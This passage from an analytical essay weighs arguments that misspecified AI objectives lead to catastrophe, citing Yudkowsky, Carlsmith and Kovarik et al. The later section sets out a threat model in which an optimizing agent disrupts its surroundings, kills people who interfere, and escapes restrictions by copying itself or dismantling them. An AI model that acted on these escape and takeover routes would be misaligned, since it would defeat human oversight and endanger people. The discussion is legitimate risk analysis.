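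The other is the phrase "slightly wrong". Yudkowsky imagines a 1,000-byte exact specification of worthwhile happiness, and says that its value drops rapidly as someone alters it. But which goals are one byte apart depends on the language the specification is written in, just as the number of mistakes in Miller's weather forecasts depends on the vocabulary used to state them.

If "slightly wrong" means that the proxy differs from the true utility by at most ε at every feasible state, the definition avoids this problem and also rules out fragility. The proxy's optimum can be at most 2ε worse than the best state, because the proxy can be at most ε too high at its own optimum and at most ε too low at the best state. So a disaster requires a large error at some feasible state, even if the error is small in every case that people have checked.

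In Neth's example, the loss depends heavily on the kind of error. If the proxy is x + 0.9y, which slightly undervalues beauty, the optimizer reaches a true utility of about 6.640 out of a possible 6.644. If the proxy leaves beauty out, the true utility drops to 4.25. Carlsmith mentions a similar objection from the researcher Katja Grace, that Yudkowsky's examples are quite specific sorts of small difference.

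Carlsmith also notes that the argument sets no minimum difference in values, so it threatens to apply between people. Classical utilitarians want to maximize happiness and minimize suffering, while negative utilitarians focus on suffering. They agree about many everyday cases, but the classical utilitarians' ideal universe is full of bliss, and the negative utilitarians' might be empty. Still, Carlsmith expects that many people, if they controlled the future, would do much better than a machine that filled it with paperclips. If so, either the argument is too strong or human values are closer together than it assumes.

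### "No people are left"

Someone worried about AI could reply that this is little comfort. "No people are left" describes a set of world states, and changing the variables changes the formula for that set but not the states in it. In those states, the human population is at the bottom of its range, while the total number of mammals could be in the middle of its range. The outcome would even be normal by the standard of Earth's history, since the planet had no people for more than 99.9 per cent of it. These facts don't affect how bad the outcome would be. Negative utilitarians might not think it bad at all, but that is a disagreement about values, which no choice of variables would resolve.

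This reply works, so the parameterization objection cannot show that powerful optimizers are safe. But the reply establishes only that extinction would be bad. Russell's claim, if it were true in the required sense, would also give a reason to *expect* harm, because it would predict what values an optimizer gives the variables its objective leaves out. Without that prediction, we need a separate argument that optimization leads to extinction.

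Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, set out what this would involve. They consider the hypothesis that virtually any goal, if an agent pursues it to the extreme, results in human extinction. "Extreme" here describes how hard the agent optimizes, not the value of any variable. Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether the hypothesis is true, but they break one argument for it into steps:

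- People's attempts to specify their values will be imperfect, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of physics.
- An agent with a misspecified goal has a reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can use almost anything as a resource.
- Enough disruption kills everyone, because people depend on their bodies and their environment. The agent might also kill people to stop them from interfering.
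- Restrictions on the agent fail, because it can act through other people, copy itself, dismantle the restrictions or do something that nobody foresaw.

None of these steps depends on how we parameterize the world. To meet the trade-off condition, the argument must show that for every reachable state in which people survive, some other reachable state scores higher on the agent's goal. If the goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, this is plausible as long as the agent can always turn people, or the land that feeds them, into more paperclips. If the agent gets the highest score for any weekly output from 13 to 17 widgets, an ordinary factory already earns that score with everyone alive, so the condition fails. The agent might still cause a disaster, for instance if it is uncertain whether the factory will keep running, but showing that would take a separate argument.

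Such an argument is hard to test in a formal model, again partly because of the choice of variables. Kovarik and colleagues hold that a model is uninformative if it treats the things people care about as basic ingredients. The most obvious example is a model in which the agent has two actions labelled "help" and "harm". Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model seems to have the same problem, since its features are the things people value, such as community well-being. The model can be used to work out what follows if well-being competes with the proxy for a shared resource, but not whether they compete this way in the physical world.

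An informative model must also let the agent take apart almost anything, include outcomes that represent extinction, and give the agent at least one realistic way around its restrictions. For a rigorous answer, experts must also be able to find near-optimal strategies in the model and prove that they are near-optimal. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model with all these properties would be too complex to analyse. If so, current methods could not determine whether the risk is real.
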